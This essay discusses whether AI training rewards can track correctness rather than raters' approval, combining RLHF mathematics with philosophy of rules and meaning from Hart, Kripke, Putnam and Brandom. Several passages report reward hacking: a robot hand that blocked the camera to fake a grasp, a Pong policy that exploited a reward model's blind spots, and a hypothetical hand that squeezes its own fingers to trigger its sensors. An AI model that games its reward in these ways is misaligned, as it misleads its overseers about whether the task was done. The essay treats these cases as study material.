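# Whether a reward signal can track an objective standard rather than raters' endorsement

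## Rewards, raters and standards of correctness

A reward signal is the number that a training procedure gives to an AI system's output, such as an answer, a program or a proof. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For many tasks the number comes from human raters, or from a second model that imitates their judgments, so it reflects what the raters approve of. Approval and correctness often coincide, but when they differ, training favors the outputs that raters approve of. Whether developers can make the reward track correctness instead is partly an engineering question and partly an old philosophical question about whether anything makes an output correct beyond the fact that competent judges would accept it.

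### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its parameters fix how probable each next token is. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. In reinforcement learning the policy receives a prompt $x$, produces an output $y$, and gets back a number $R(x,y)$. The aim is to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward that the policy earns with parameters $\theta$. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out the standard method, the policy gradient. Its simplest version, REINFORCE, is

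$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers $x$ with $y$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which a small change of the parameters makes that output more probable. The reward sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. Averaging over many sampled outputs gives the update.

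The derivation shows why rewards can come from any source. $J$ is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its reward. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so only $\pi_\theta$ needs differentiating, and the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the sum back into an average that samples can estimate. Because $R$ is never differentiated, the reward can come from a person's click, a program's exit code or the roll of a die. But only the reward's value enters the update, so an answer that earned 1 because it was true is weighted the same as one that earned 1 because a rater liked its tone. Later variants such as GRPO sample several answers to one prompt, subtract the group's mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. This makes learning more stable but adds no information about why an answer earned its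 reward.

### Where the number comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model saves labour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to modern neural networks, pointed out that having a person score everything a policy produces would take far too many hours. Its raters compared two outputs and picked the better one instead of giving scores, because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently.

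Scores then have to be inferred from choices. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each output a score $r$ such that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If one output scores 1 point higher, raters are predicted to choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them would not change any prediction.

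Truth affects this procedure only through raters' responses to it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. That assumption accounts for occasional slips, but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. Such a mistake is indistinguishable from a preference, so it becomes part of the fitted scores.

The other main source of reward is an external check, which grades an output without a rater. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines these verifiable rewards as either a score of 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not, or a score computed by a deterministic checker such as a suite of unit tests.

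### Three scores for one answer

$S$ is the standard that makes an output correct or good, treated as a score. $V$ is the raters' verdict on the output, or endorsement of it. $R$ is the reward given in training. Suppose someone with an ordinary cold asks a model whether antibiotics would help, and raters compare two replies. The figures in this example are invented.

| Reply | $S$ (standard) | $V$ (share of raters who prefer it) | $R$ (reward model) |
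|---|---|---|---|
| "No. Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics do nothing to viruses." | 1 | 30% | −0.42 |
| "Yes, a short course should clear it up in a few days." | 0 | 70% | +0.42 |

The reward model here fits the raters' preferences exactly. Their 70–30 split corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and centring the two scores on zero gives the last column. If the policy gives each reply half the time, the policy gradient pushes the log-odds of the false reply by $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.85 \approx +0.21$, so the false reply becomes more common. If training used $S$ as the reward instead, with the same formula and policy, the push would be $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0 - 1) = -0.25$, and the false reply would become less common.

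$R$ can also drift away from $V$. In one set of runs, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model only to comparisons gathered at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced very long rallies. The comparisons came from a program that always chose the clip with more game points, so $V$ matched $S$ and the error was entirely in $R$. DeepMind's post about the same work, *Learning through human feedback*, explains that the policy keeps exploring after feedback stops, and the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations on which it has no data.

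Technical papers draw a similar distinction, though they define the true reward differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes a true reward that nobody can access and a proxy that training maximises instead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also separates a "ground truth" reward from a proxy, but for RLHF it defines the ground truth as a function that captures human preferences. That definition makes $V$ the target, which is clearly wrong for the question about antibiotics but may be right for other tasks. In the chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States, and notes that the question about the president has a clear right answer. Philosophers disagree about whether poems have a standard beyond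 what readers prefer, and using a separate symbol, $S$, does not settle the matter.

### Hart's scorer

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart answered a similar claim about law, that it is simply whatever the courts say it is. He imagined a game in which the players at first apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. They then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. From that point "the score is what the scorer says it is", in the sense that nobody else's opinion affects the result. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. A drunk, dishonest or mistaken scorer may record a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, and the run counts even though the ruling is wrong. Allowing appeals doesn't remove the problem, because a fallible person must still make the final decision.

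Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer cannot make a mistake in this game, because there is nothing to get right. A player who announces the score can only be predicting what the scorer will say, whereas in the ordinary game the player is unofficially applying the scoring rule.

Reward in training is final in Hart's sense, because the learning algorithm has no way to overturn it and a mistaken reward changes the parameters as much as a deserved one. A final reward can still be wrong, and the raters who produce it are not necessarily playing what Hart calls "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. A rater who checks a proof is trying to apply a standard, as an honest scorer does. A reward model, however, is trained to predict raters' rulings,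 whether the raters are applying a standard or using their own discretion.

Real practices do not always fall on one side. Hart held that any rule has a core of settled meaning and an "open texture" around it, where the official has to choose. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, reads him as granting judges some discretion but never scorer's discretion. Cricket itself is a mixed case. Lenta and Beck (2006), in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence*, point out that its laws make the umpire's own certainty part of the rule, since a batsman is not out unless the umpire is sure. They discuss a ball that strikes the batsman's leg in front of the stumps and is then caught by a fielder. The batsman is out caught if the ball brushed the bat first, and out leg before wicket if it did not. An umpire who cannot tell whether it did knows that the batsman is out but apparently must still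 rule him not out. So a standard can refer to the state of mind of the person who applies it and still depend on facts about the play that the person can get wrong.

Hart thought that a game survives occasional bad rulings, but that if bad rulings become common and players keep accepting them, the game becomes one of scorer's discretion. The same could happen to a standard for model outputs if raters stopped trying to apply it.

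### The Euthyphro question

Plato raises the general form of this issue in the *Euthyphro* (Perseus translation). Euthyphro proposes that the holy is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is holy. Socrates replies that a thing is beloved only because someone loves it, just as a thing is carried only because someone carries it. If being holy explains the gods' love, and their love explains being god-beloved, then being holy and being god-beloved cannot be the same property, even if exactly the same things have both.

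The philosopher Crispin Wright turned this into a general test, the Euthyphro Contrast, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. Both sides accept that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, but they disagree about whether the gods' love makes the act pious or is a response to its piety. Philosophers call a property response-dependent when a thing has it because suitable judges would respond to the thing in a certain way.

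For $S$ and $V$ this means that no amount of agreement between them can show which determines which. Even if mathematicians accepted all and only the valid proofs, we could still ask whether they accept the proofs because they are valid or the proofs are valid because they accept them. The answer affects what we should do once a policy starts to search for outputs that raters will like. If correctness is independent of the verdict, the search may find incorrect outputs that everyone accepts, but if correctness consists in a verdict of this kind, any output that receives it is correct.

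Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates observes that people settle disputes about number, size and weight by calculating, measuring and weighing, while disputes about right and wrong make them enemies. This distinction is close to the one between tasks with and without an external check. It differs from the Euthyphro Contrast because a question may have an answer independent of every judge even when there is no instrument for finding it.

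### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early RLHF experiment in which raters endorsed failed attempts at a task and the reward followed their endorsement. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged it from video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

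The repair makes sense only if the raters had made a mistake about something, as Hart's ordinary scorer can. In a game of scorer's discretion, there would have been nothing to repair. But the repair gave people a better view, so the case shows only that an actual verdict can be wrong, not that a verdict shared by every competent and well-placed judge could be.

Human raters can also be good guides. For most of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a programmed reward, hid it from the learning algorithm, and used it afterwards to measure success. This let them compare human raters with a synthetic rater whose choices followed the hidden reward exactly. On simulated robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, and in one task they did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour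 a robot that stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On one game, Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never beat the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge. This kind of measurement requires a programmed reward, and people use RLHF mainly for tasks that have none.

Three questions are easy to run together here:

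1. Can $S$ differ from $V$, even when the judges are competent and all agree? No training run can answer this alone, since anyone who reports a gap has already assumed some standard to measure it by.
2. Can developers tie $R$ to $S$? There might be correct answers that no available procedure recognises. Conversely, someone who thinks that mathematical correctness rests on a shared convention can still use a proof checker to reward it without consulting a rater.
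3. Does the trained policy acquire $S$, or only whatever earns $R$? Suppose the engineers had rewarded pressure on sensors in the robot's fingertips instead of a rater's approval. The reward would have lain closer to grasping, and the policy might still have learned to squeeze its own fingers together.

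## The view that correctness is what practitioners agree on

Some philosophers hold that an output cannot be wrong once every competent judge has accepted it. On this view, $S$ cannot differ from $V$, as long as $V$ is the practitioners' settled verdict and not one tired rater's judgment. The best argument for the view, which can seem to confuse truth with popularity, starts from the question of what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another. It uses the example of addition, where an independent standard seems most secure.

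### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a commentary on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "+" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as

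$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If you meant quus by the plus sign and want to use it as you did before, you should answer 5. Kripke agreed that the suggestion that you meant quus is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows you perfect recall of everything you have done and everything that has gone through your mind. If you still can't find the fact, the reason can't be a lack of evidence, so the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists.

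Your past sums can't settle whether you meant plus or quus, because both give the same answer to all of them. Appealing to a general method you had in mind, such as counting two heaps together, doesn't settle it either, because you have only ever counted finitely many things and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as well. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, runs the argument with "green". You may have meant "grue", which applies to green things before some future date and to blue things afterwards. Remembering that you resolved never to use "green" for a thing that would have to change colour to keep the name doesn't rule this out, because the sceptic can give "colour" a deviant meaning too.

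Kripke raised three objections to the view that what you mean is fixed by how you were disposed to answer, even for sums nobody set you. First, human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, and a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits everything you are disposed to do. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions determined what she meant, 28 would be correct. Third, meaning addition is supposed to settle what you should say, but a disposition only concerns what you will say. Appealing to calculating machines doesn't help, because they have finite capacity too, and we can only count something as a breakdown if we know what the designer meant the machine to compute.

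Simon Blackburn argued that you may be disposed to give the right sum even for numbers too long for you ever to add, just as a glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though no glass will ever get there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be an ordinary glass there, while a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

The hypothesis that you meant plus is also simpler than the hypothesis that you meant quus. Kripke answered that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is such a fact. Wright thinks this reverses the order of the argument, since the sceptic is entitled to that denial only if the argument succeeds. His own objection to the appeal to simplicity is that you do not find out what you mean by "+" by inferring the best explanation of your old sums. David Lewis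 made simplicity part of what determines your meaning. He held that adding is a more natural thing to intend than "quadding", so a person with your history intends to add. Boghossian doubts that a notion of naturalness meant for physical properties can also rank mathematical functions.

The remaining candidates are inner states, such as a distinctive feeling of meaning plus. But that feeling, if there is one, has no bearing on what the answer to 68 + 57 should be. One could instead say that meaning plus is a basic state that does not consist in anything else. Kripke thought this desperate because it leaves the state completely mysterious. The argument is probably weakest here. Colin McGinn and Boghossian think Kripke dismissed this view too quickly, since nothing in the argument shows that facts about meaning must consist in facts of some other kind.

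### The same argument with labelled outputs

Suppose raters label outputs as correct or incorrect, and a rule is any way of sorting all possible outputs into those two groups. If the raters have labelled $n$ of $N$ possible outputs, $2^{N-n}$ rules fit every label. With only 20 outputs unlabelled, 1,048,576 rules fit, and if outputs can be any length, infinitely many do. For example, if raters have seen only proofs under 500 lines and their labels fit the rule "accept valid proofs", the labels also fit the rule "accept valid proofs under 500 lines and reject all longer ones".

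Engineers know a version of this problem, because any learning method must favour some rules over others to go beyond its examples. In practice, a trained model will do something definite with a 600-line proof. But Kripke asks whether there is any fact about which rule the raters were applying, by which the model's treatment of that proof would be right or wrong. More labels rule out some candidate rules but leave infinitely many, and raters must also interpret any written guidelines. If the sceptic is right, the raters' heads contain no hidden function $S$ for better statistics to recover.

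### Agreement in place of facts

Kripke called his response a "sceptical solution" because it accepts that no fact makes it true that Jones means addition by "+". He asked instead when we may say that Jones means addition, and what we gain by saying it. We may say it when Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and when his wrong answers look like slips in a familiar procedure, unlike the answer 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the parallel case of "green", where we may judge that a speaker means green if we observe that her use agrees with ours. The practice is useful because when we ask for five apples, we want a grocer who counts as we do. None of this applies to a person considered apart from any community.

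Kripke drew on remarks in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 201, Wittgenstein states the paradox that a rule could not determine any course of action, because every action accords with the rule on some interpretation. He blames the assumption that following a rule always means interpreting it. In section 202, he adds that obeying a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it. In section 258, he imagines someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes the same mark whenever it seems to come back. The diarist can't distinguish a sensation that is the same from one that only seems the same. Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here, because whatever seems right to the diarist is right.

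In section 241 an imagined critic asks whether human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life", not in opinions. In section 242 he compares this agreement to agreement in measurements. If people who measured the same table kept getting wildly different lengths, there would be no such thing as measuring it; even when their results generally agree, a person can still get the length wrong.

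These remarks allow a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, raters must agree about most cases for "correct" to mean anything, but they could all be mistaken about a particular output. On the strong reading, they could not all be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, philosophers have argued since 1954 over whether Wittgenstein held a community view at all. Wright thinks Kripke misread Wittgenstein.

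Wright had nonetheless argued for something close to the strong reading in his 1980 book *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics*. On this view, an individual can go wrong because other people can correct them, but the community has no higher authority to correct it, and so no standard that it could meet or miss. In Hart's cricket example, this means that umpires can misapply the scoring rule individually but not collectively. Wright summarised the position in 1984 by saying that the community "ultimately fares no better" than the lone speaker in achieving objective meaning, though its shared practice does support a "thinner" notion of correctness. He was arguing against the idea that what we mean already settles the truth of statements that nobody has investigated. If that idea fails, an unread 600-line proof is not yet valid in the way most people suppose.

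### Red, funny and correct

A person can reach a similar conclusion about a particular subject without accepting Kripke's argument. A response-dependent account of a property C starts from a biconditional, a statement that two things are true in exactly the same cases:

$$x \text{ is } C \iff \text{suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would judge that } x \text{ is } C$$

Something is red if and only if people with normal colour vision would judge it red in daylight. Likewise, a joke is funny if and only if people with a good sense of humour would find it funny, and something is square if and only if people with good eyesight and a ruler would judge it square. These statements have the same form, but they differ in whether the property explains the judgment or the judgment explains the property. People judge a thing square because of its shape. But a joke seems to be funny because people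 would find it funny, as it is hard to see what its funniness could be apart from its power to amuse someone. Philosophers disagree about whether red is a way of looking to creatures like us or a physical property of surfaces that our eyes detect.

The biconditional has content only if we can pick out the suitable judges without mentioning C. If "suitable" just means "disposed to get it right", the formula holds for every property, including the number of moons a planet has. We can describe normal vision and daylight without mentioning red. This is harder for "funny", because the obvious test of a sense of humour is whether a person laughs at funny things. "Valid proof" has the same difficulty, since the biconditional is trivial if we define the suitable mathematicians as those who accept all and only valid proofs. If we instead pick them out by their training and by whether other mathematicians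 recognise them, the biconditional is a real claim that might be false.

The judges may also change. Suppose a drug in the water supply made everyone laugh at train timetables. If being funny depends on what people find funny at the time, timetables would have become funny. A defender of this view can avoid that result by tying being funny to people's actual present responses, without the drug. The choice between these two versions matters for training because a widely used model could gradually change the taste of the people who rate it.

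Wright has applied an account of this kind to intention, in which a person's own best judgment, rather than a community's, determines what that person intends. So someone might well think that what is funny depends on an audience, that what a person intends depends on that person, and that whether antibiotics cure colds depends on neither.

### Approval as the target of training

If the view is right about some task, then once a reward perfectly matched the verdicts of the right people, there would be no further standard for it to track, because it would make no sense to ask whether the practitioners' settled verdict was itself correct. Raters could still make mistakes, samples could be small, and a reward model could misrepresent the judgments it was trained on, as happened when a policy learned to prolong rallies in Pong. These are all failures to find out what the practitioners think,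 or would think with a clear view and enough time, and developers can reduce them by collecting more and better judgments.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on learning from preferences, separately proposed "approval-directed" agents, which have this structure. His imagined agent, Arthur, considers each available action $a$, estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate it after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

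$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Hugh's considered rating of } a\big]$$

Christiano's reasons concerned safety. An agent that pursues a mistaken goal may resist correction, whereas Arthur should merely become lackadaisical if his overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions superficially. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design, or approve a more capable overseer.

The proposal makes $V$ the target, but Christiano did not claim that approval is what makes an action good. He allowed that Hugh might rate an action highly because he failed to understand it. He also accepted that the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, since Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. If correctness were agreement among practitioners, and Hugh stood for all of them, requiring his approval would rule out no good actions. That is hard to believe about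 chess, where a move that every grandmaster dislikes can still force mate.

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, come closer to the philosophical view. They treat alignment as a match between what people expect and what a machine does, and they read the later Wittgenstein as holding that 3 + 3 makes 6 because of how people learn to use the signs rather than because of mathematical structure. People follow rules alike when they share psychological, social and cultural influences, which a machine working only from the symbols lacks. They propose, among other things, that trainers tell the machine whether it carried out a command satisfactorily but never why, since explanations would only give it more words to interpret. The machine would pair each verdict with information about the trainer's background. They also say that in a situation nobody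 has foreseen, an output could surprise or annoy people, but there is no standard by which to call it a mistake until people develop a shared way of judging such cases.

### Whose agreement?

Wittgenstein observed that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, but raters often disagree. When they do, anyone who holds this view has to decide which community counts. In the earlier example about antibiotics for a cold, most raters preferred the false answer. One option is to say that a divided community has no standard, so neither reply is correct. Another is to side with the majority. Most people would want to ask doctors instead, but it is hard to say why. If doctors count because they are right about colds more often than other people, we are using a standard that does not depend on agreement. If they count because the rest of us defer to them, then astrologers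 would set the standard for colds in a society that deferred to astrologers.

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya suggest that developers could build different software for different groups of people. That would work well for etiquette or the tone of a letter, but for antibiotics it would mean that two models could give opposite answers, each correct for its own group. By contrast, Pettit's *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* describes how people who teach and learn from one another come to recognise that if they apply a word differently, at least one of them is not operating properly. This fits how raters argue over a label, since they try to find the error rather than simply conclude that they belong to two communities.

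This view also needs an account of what makes a group of raters a community. Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, argues that a person can follow a rule only while belonging to a group whose other members follow the same rule. Kripke's condition is weaker, since it lets us count even a castaway as a rule-follower if he passes the tests we apply to one another. A company that hired raters only if they matched its own staff on trial questions would be using something like Kripke's test. But Kusch thinks that standards arise when people challenge and correct each other, and contractors who label outputs without seeing one another's work may do little of that.

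### When everyone makes the same mistake

Kripke rejected dispositions as the source of meaning partly because people are disposed to make mistakes. Blackburn and Boghossian object that communities are too. In Boghossian's example, a person may call a cow a horse on a dark night, and so would nearly anyone else there. If the community's dispositions fixed the meaning of "horse", the word would apply to horses and also to cows on dark nights, and nobody would have made a mistake. Blackburn, whom Kusch quotes, compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life. If a group can create a standard by noticing that its members agree, then one person should be able to create one by agreeing with their own earlier judgments. John McDowell makes the related point that Wittgenstein's remark about the diary applies in the plural. If agreement is the standard, whatever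 seems right to us will be right, so we cannot talk about "right" either.

Donna Summerfield replies, and Kusch agrees, that this treats the community as one large individual. For each member of a community, there is a difference between what seems right to that member and what is right, but there is no such difference for an isolated person. Michael Esfeld adds, against Blackburn, that two people who disagree can argue until they converge, while a past self cannot reply. If Esfeld is right, a thousand verdicts from copies of one model are more like one person's judgments at different times than a community's, unless the copies can dispute one another's judgments.

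Esfeld's reply to Blackburn seems right, but neither Esfeld nor Summerfield deals with the case of the cow, in which everyone present agrees. They explain only how one person can be wrong by the standards of others. A defender of the community view can say that the same people would take back their verdict in the morning, and that the community's real verdict includes its later corrections. This also covers the robot hand that seemed to be grasping an object, since raters changed their minds once they could judge depth. But the defender then has to say why the morning's verdict counts for more than the night's. If the reason is that people can tell cows from horses in daylight, the difference between cows and horses was the standard all along. Jared Warren has tried to define normal conditions for an individual without mentioning meaning, as those in which the person is clear-headed, sober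 and rested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following objects that such conditions don't guarantee that what the person says is correct, and the same goes for a clear-headed community. Wittgenstein wrote that justifications come to an end and that we then say, "This is simply what I do." The defender could likewise say that the community ranks daylight above darkness and has no further reason for it.

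Kripke avoids the problem of the cow because he does not define the correct answer as the one that most people would give. He warned that such a definition would be a community-wide version of the dispositional theory and open to some of the same criticisms. His solution only describes when we are entitled to say that someone means addition. But it accepts the sceptic's argument that there are no facts about meaning, which creates a different problem. Wright points out that whether a statement is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. If there is no fact about what it means, there can hardly be a fact about whether it is true. This applies to every statement, including "the raters agree" and the sceptic's own conclusion. Boghossian argues that the solution is incoherent because, even if talk of meaning does some job other than stating facts, there must be a fact about which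 uses of it are correct, and the sceptic has denied that there are any such facts.

The sceptical solution therefore looks unstable, and the strong reading still needs an explanation of the cow case. The objections count much less against the weaker claim that standards depend on shared practice, or against response-dependent accounts of particular properties such as being funny. Some philosophers try to keep the link with judges by defining correctness as what ideal observers would say. Others, including Robert Brandom and John Haugeland, accept that standards have a social origin but argue that a whole community can still be wrong.

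## The view that correctness can outrun everyone's verdict

People invented the word "gold" and chose how to use it, but that does not mean they decide which lumps of metal are gold. Someone who thinks $S$ can differ from $V$ even when every competent judge agrees can therefore accept that standards have a social origin. They claim only that setting a standard does not give a community final authority over what meets it.

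### Gold before chemistry

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Suppose that Archimedes owned a lump of metal that passed every test anyone could perform in his day, including weighing it in water, and that every goldsmith in Syracuse called it gold. A modern chemist would find that it is an alloy with no gold in it. On Putnam's view, Archimedes and the goldsmiths were wrong. They used their word for whatever had the same underlying nature as the ordinary samples around them, and they could do that without knowing what the nature was:

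$$x \text{ is gold} \iff x \text{ has the same underlying nature as these samples}$$

People supply the samples and the intention to name a single substance, but what else counts as gold depends on the metal itself. The lump is not gold because its atoms do not have 79 protons. Unlike the response-dependent formulas for "red" and "funny", the formula for "gold" does not mention judges.

Putnam's other example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Yet in the passage that *The Pragmatism Reader* reprints, Putnam holds that "water" on Earth applied to H₂O in 1750 just as much as in 1950. If a barrel of XYZ had reached London in 1750, everyone there would have mistakenly called it water.

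Martin Kusch's account of rules suggests an objection. He thinks people settle what a rule requires only as they apply it. When he and his wife agreed to go running every morning, they had not thought about visiting relatives or hangovers, and each decision about such cases added to the rule. If words work the same way, ancient usage had not already excluded the lump, and chemists excluded it only when they declined to call it gold. Kusch develops this idea in *Knowledge by Agreement*. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that he offers a "finitist semantics" to answer "realist" intuitions about truth, and that this semantics supports a form of relativism.

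Kusch's point limits Putnam's argument but doesn't defeat it. Some words do behave as Kusch describes. In the nineteenth century, mineralogists found that "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. People could have kept the name for only one of them, but they went on using it for both, and it is hard to believe that earlier usage required this. Other cases aren't open in this way. When an assayer cuts into a gilded bar and finds lead, the buyer learns the answer to a question he already had, and nobody has to decide how to extend the word "gold".

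More seriously, the argument works only if there is a hidden nature for investigators to find, and valid proofs and well-written programs do not share anything like an atomic number.

### Sofas and atoms

Tyler Burge's argument is broader. He is best known for anti-individualism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes as the thesis that the nature of most mental states that represent something depends on more than the individual who has them. In "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986), he asked what gives the most competent speakers their authority over a word.

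Suppose speakers agree that sofas are pieces of furniture made for sitting on. They reach an account like this by testing it on examples and repairing it when one does not fit, and they see each repair as correcting a mistake, not choosing a new meaning. So a person can know the agreed account, use the word as well as anyone, and still wonder whether the account is true. Burge imagined someone who comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse under a person's weight. The suspicion is false, but the doubter understands the word "sofa" and could test the suspicion by loading sofas with weights. In a society where similar objects really did have that function, a person with the same history and suspicion would be right. *Intellect and Concept*, which builds on Burge's paper, argues that existing theories of concepts fail because they overlook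 intellectual norms of this sort.

The sofa example shows that we can conceive of an error in an account that every expert accepts. There are real examples in science, such as nineteenth-century chemists' common description of atoms as indivisible. After the discovery of the electron in 1897, physicists concluded that atoms have parts, not that there are no atoms.

The two examples differ in what makes the shared account wrong. Atoms have parts whatever people do, but the function of sofas depends on how people use them. If everyone had the wrong theory of sofas, they would be wrong about their own practice, which would still set the standard. Similarly, raters' written guidelines may misdescribe the standard they actually apply.

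### A game without an official scorer

Robert Brandom tries to show that any community whose members give each other reasons must already allow for the possibility that all of them are wrong. He says in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that whether people apply a concept correctly depends on how things are, not on what "all of us" believe about them (quoted in Reichard 2010, *Brandom's Pragmatist Inferentialism and the Problem of Objectivity*).

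In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom models conversation as a game in which every player keeps score on every other. The score records each player's commitments and entitlements. Asserting "The swatch is red" commits the speaker to "The swatch is coloured". Other players may ask for reasons, and the speaker is entitled to the claim only if there are good ones. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green".

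Suppose Ana says a lump of metal is gold, and Ben, who has assayed it, thinks it is an alloy. In his score for Ana, Ben records that she is committed to the lump's being gold, and perhaps that her evidence entitled her to say so. He also counts her claim as incorrect. Ana can keep score on Ben in the same way. Unlike Hart's cricket match, Brandom's game has no official scorer whose ruling is final. Each player distinguishes between what is correct and what somebody takes to be correct, though they disagree about which claims fall on which side. Brandom thinks objectivity consists in this shared distinction. He refuses to identify it with the community's common view, because then that view could not be wrong.

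He then compares two claims:

1. The swatch is red.
2. I am entitled to claim that the swatch is red.

"The swatch is red" and "I am entitled to say that the swatch is red" differ in content, even though I would normally assert them in the same circumstances. If rational beings had never evolved, the swatch could still be red, but I would not be entitled to say anything. If there were no swatch but something stimulated my optic nerve exactly as a red swatch would, I could be entitled to say that the swatch is red, but the claim would be false. The same is true if we replace "I am entitled" with "every competent judge is entitled". So a rater who labels a proof valid is not predicting what other raters will say, whereas a company that pays raters for matching the majority is asking them for that prediction.

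Hale and Wright, in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, agree that such claims differ but deny that Brandom has explained how. He wants to explain what claims mean by the rules of the game, so he can't appeal to their meanings when he decides which moves rule out which. If the evidence that entitles a speaker to one of the two claims always entitles her to the other, any rule that removes her entitlement to one removes it for both, and the rules can't tell the claims apart. If Brandom says she could be entitled to only one, the claims already differ in when she may assert them, and he didn't need the distinction between commitment and entitlement to tell them apart.

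They also compare "All ravens are black" with "We have good evidence that all ravens are black, and no significant counter-evidence". A grey raven nesting in the Cairngorms would make the first false and leave the second true. But anyone *entitled* to say it is there has significant counter-evidence, so that entitlement is incompatible with both claims. We can tell the claims apart only by looking at what they say, which is what Brandom set out to explain.

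Brandom gives a partial answer in a note that credits Wright. He allows that two claims with different incompatibilities can be alike only in the entitlement a speaker has at first sight, before anyone checks for clashes with her other commitments. But that check requires knowing which claims are incompatible, so his answer seems to assume part of what he wanted to derive.

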